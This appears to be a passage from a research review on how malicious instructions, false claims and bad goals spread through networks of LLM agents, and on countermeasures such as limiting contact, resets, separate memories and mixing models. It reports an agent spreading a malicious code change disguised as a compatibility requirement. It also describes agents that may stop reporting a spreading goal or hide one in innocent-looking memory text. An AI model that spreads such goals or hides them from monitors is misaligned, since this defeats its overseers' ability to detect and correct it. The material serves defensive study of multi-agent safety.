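*AECP* (2026) tests an extreme restriction on contact, in which coding agents can share their work but can't send each other free messages. In each of 20 trials, one agent tried to spread a malicious code change by calling it a compatibility requirement. With free messaging, the instruction reached other agents in 19 trials, and they adopted it in eight. Without messaging, it reached no other agents. This last result follows almost directly from removing messaging, and the trials didn't cover instructions hidden in shared code or files.

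Closing channels also stops agents from correcting one another. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a network can have enough links for accuracy but too few for an error to spread. In their example, each of 32 agents has a clue that is right 65% of the time and takes a majority vote with its neighbours. An agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

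Suppose a carrier exposes each neighbour to an error 0.12 times on average before someone corrects it. If a third of exposures lead to adoption, *R* is 0.04 times the number of neighbours, so it stays below 1 with up to 24 neighbours. Any number from 16 to 24 therefore meets both requirements. If two-thirds of exposures lead to adoption, *R* is 1.28 with just 16 neighbours, so no network meets both.

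Extra links raise the risk only if they increase total contact. If an agent divides a fixed number of messages among more neighbours, each neighbour receives fewer and *R* stays the same in this model. In a small experiment with six grok-4.3 agents, where extra links did increase contact, an agent with a false claim converted an average of 0.67 others when it had two neighbours and 1.67 when it had five. In both cases, a third of the neighbours adopted the claim.

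The calculation assumes that the clues are independent, so it overstates how much copies gain from comparing opinions. Restricting contact may therefore reduce their accuracy very little when they would only have compared opinions. The loss is larger when one copy has found something the others haven't seen, such as a broken tool.

How far an idea spreads also depends on which agents are linked. Banerjee and Moghaddas compared 30-agent networks with the same number of links. A borderline claim reached 67% of agents on average when an agent's neighbours tended to be linked to each other, and 43% when the links were mostly random. In a close-knit group, an agent is more likely to hear the claim from several neighbours. Dividing a population into small teams could therefore keep an idea from reaching other teams, but make it more likely to take over the team where it starts.

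### Wiping and restoring agents

Even a reset that clears an agent's context and restores its files must come quickly to stop the spread. If a carrier meets one new agent an hour and infects 55% of those it meets, *R* is below 1 only when carriers stay infected for less than about 1.8 hours on average.

A restored agent is as easy to infect as it was before. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that an operator would need to reset most infected agents at once, or the idea could spread through the network again. If an operator restores 990 of 1,000 carriers and *R* is 2.75, the remaining ten lead to more than 1,000 new carriers in the fifth generation. Adding a warning during the reset would help by making the restored agents harder to infect.

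Removing the original source of an idea may not help once a group has accepted it. Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually added agents that never gave up a claim. Once the whole group accepted the claim, they gradually reduced the number of these agents to zero. The other agents kept believing it because each still had neighbours that did. The effect was strongest for implausible claims, which were hard to establish but nearly as hard to remove as plausible ones. The researchers used two small, older models and gave the agents no new evidence against the claim, but the result is still a good reason to act before an idea has majority support.

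Deleting messages also fails when copies can come up with the idea again. After OpenAI erased its agents' first message board, new agents started another within days. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) points out that copies can lose their independence before they interact, because they share the same prior, and that fixing this requires a different remedy than fixing influence between agents. A developer can test which remedy it needs by giving isolated copies the same task. If they also produce the idea, changing the model will probably help more than deleting messages.

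### Managing long-term memory

Redwood Research proposes several ways to stop a bad goal from spreading through long-term memory. A developer could give groups of instances separate memories, run some instances with no memory, or periodically delete the memory. A developer that also retrains the model as it works could return to an earlier version of the weights.

Separate memories limit how far each occurrence of a goal can spread. In the earlier example, a goal arose about ten times in ten million sessions. If the developer divides those sessions among 1,000 separate memories, at least 990 should remain unaffected unless the goal spreads by another route. But if an instance discovers a better way to do its job, instances that use the other 999 memories won't learn about it. Deleting memories has a similar drawback, since the developer can lose months of useful notes along with a few bad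 ones.

Redwood Research also suggests asking the AI itself to look for signs that a goal is spreading. The AI has an advantage because it is assumed to have started out mostly well-intentioned, but it may stop reporting the goal if it reads a memory that persuades it to adopt the goal. The developer could instead count how often instances refer to each memory and check whether particular memories change what instances do. A sudden rise in references may only mean that a memory is useful, so the developer would need to inspect the memory before deciding whether to delete it.

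An AI's memory is easier to inspect if it is stored as ordinary text. Redwood Research warns that storing it as text may make the AI less capable than storing its internal activity would, and that instances may still be able to hide a goal in innocent-looking text. It also recommends repeating safety tests while the AI is in use, although the staff who run them may already be busy with the next model.

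### Mixing different models

Mixing models reduces shared susceptibility, but how much this helps depends on which models the operator mixes. Suppose an idea infects copies of model A in 55% of meetings and copies of model B in 5%, and each carrier meets five agents at random. *R* is 2.75 if all the agents run on A and 0.25 if they all run on B. In an equal mixture it is 1.5, so the idea still spreads. The idea dies out only if A makes up less than 30% of the population. An operator that uses only B would therefore make this outbreak more likely by adding A to diversify.

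*Contagion Networks* (2026) measures a similar spread factor for the preferences that agents use when evaluating work. It was 1.402 in a fully connected group where every agent ran on the same model, and 1.296 in a group that mixed GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. Random evaluations gave about 1.19, so mixing models removed roughly half of the excess over chance. Some shared susceptibility probably remains because different models often have similar architectures and training methods, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* notes.

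Mixing models also has a benefit unrelated to harmful ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a mixed group produced more varied ideas across 20 topics than any of the single-model groups.

However, agents on different models may understand each other less well. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from the same family are substantially better at making matching choices without talking. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tested a stag hunt, a game in which players gain most if they all cooperate but lose out if they cooperate alone. Agents from four model families had the most trouble cooperating when they couldn't communicate. Letting them talk greatly increased cooperation, but it also gave them a channel through which harmful ideas could spread.

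A weaker partner can lower a stronger model's performance even when the two can talk. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), pairs of agents had to solve mazes together, and OpenAI's o3 did worse with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini than with a copy of itself. The mixed pair scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. In one conversation that GPT-4.1-mini started, o3 partly imitated its partner's less careful way of describing the maze.

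Pairing two different models doesn't always hurt performance. In one condition of a negotiation game in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), every mixed pair beat the stronger model paired with itself. An operator would have to test the specific models on the job to see whether mixing them helps or hurts.

### Testing which ideas a model spreads

Before releasing a model, a developer could run groups of its copies in realistic settings, such as coding teams, simulated businesses and social networks. During ordinary work, one copy would introduce a slogan, a political position or a false claim, and testers would track how far it spread. If falsehoods or harmful norms spread easily, the developer could delay the release or retrain the model.

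Such a test needs isolated copies as a control, to show how often the idea appears without contact. It also needs matched true and false claims, to show whether the model favours true ones or repeats whatever it hears. Testers should supply evidence against an idea after the group has accepted it, because even a good idea can do harm if the group can no longer revise it. They would also need groups of several sizes, since the naming games revealed biases that didn't appear in a single agent with an empty context.

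Redwood Research suggests that developers test long-term memory by planting bad goals in artificial memories and checking whether instances pass them on. This would test whether a known goal can spread, but it is less useful for predicting which goals will develop over months of real use.

### Larger and more capable populations

Small tests can miss an infection rate high enough to sustain spread in a large population. If none of 300 agents adopts a message and passes it on, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. A large population also produces more variants of each idea, some of which may spread despite a warning that stopped the original.

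Spread could also be harder among agents in ordinary use, because many have work to do, fixed instructions and much briefer contact than agents in the virus chain had. This may be one reason Papadopoulos and colleagues found no sustained spread on Moltbook. But they hardly tested long contexts, and an agent that works with the same group for weeks might hear an idea many times.

Results from single-model groups may not apply to groups that mix models either. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (2026) studied groups of five copies and leaves open whether a model that ignores messages from its own copies would answer a different model.

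More capable agents may be better at recognising a harmful request, but also better at writing a persuasive one. The virus chain doesn't show which effect is larger, since some of the more capable models resisted and others didn't. Researchers could measure this by having several generations of models write messages for one another, with and without the warning. If newer models persuade older ones more often than they resist older models' messages, a warning that works today will need regular retesting.
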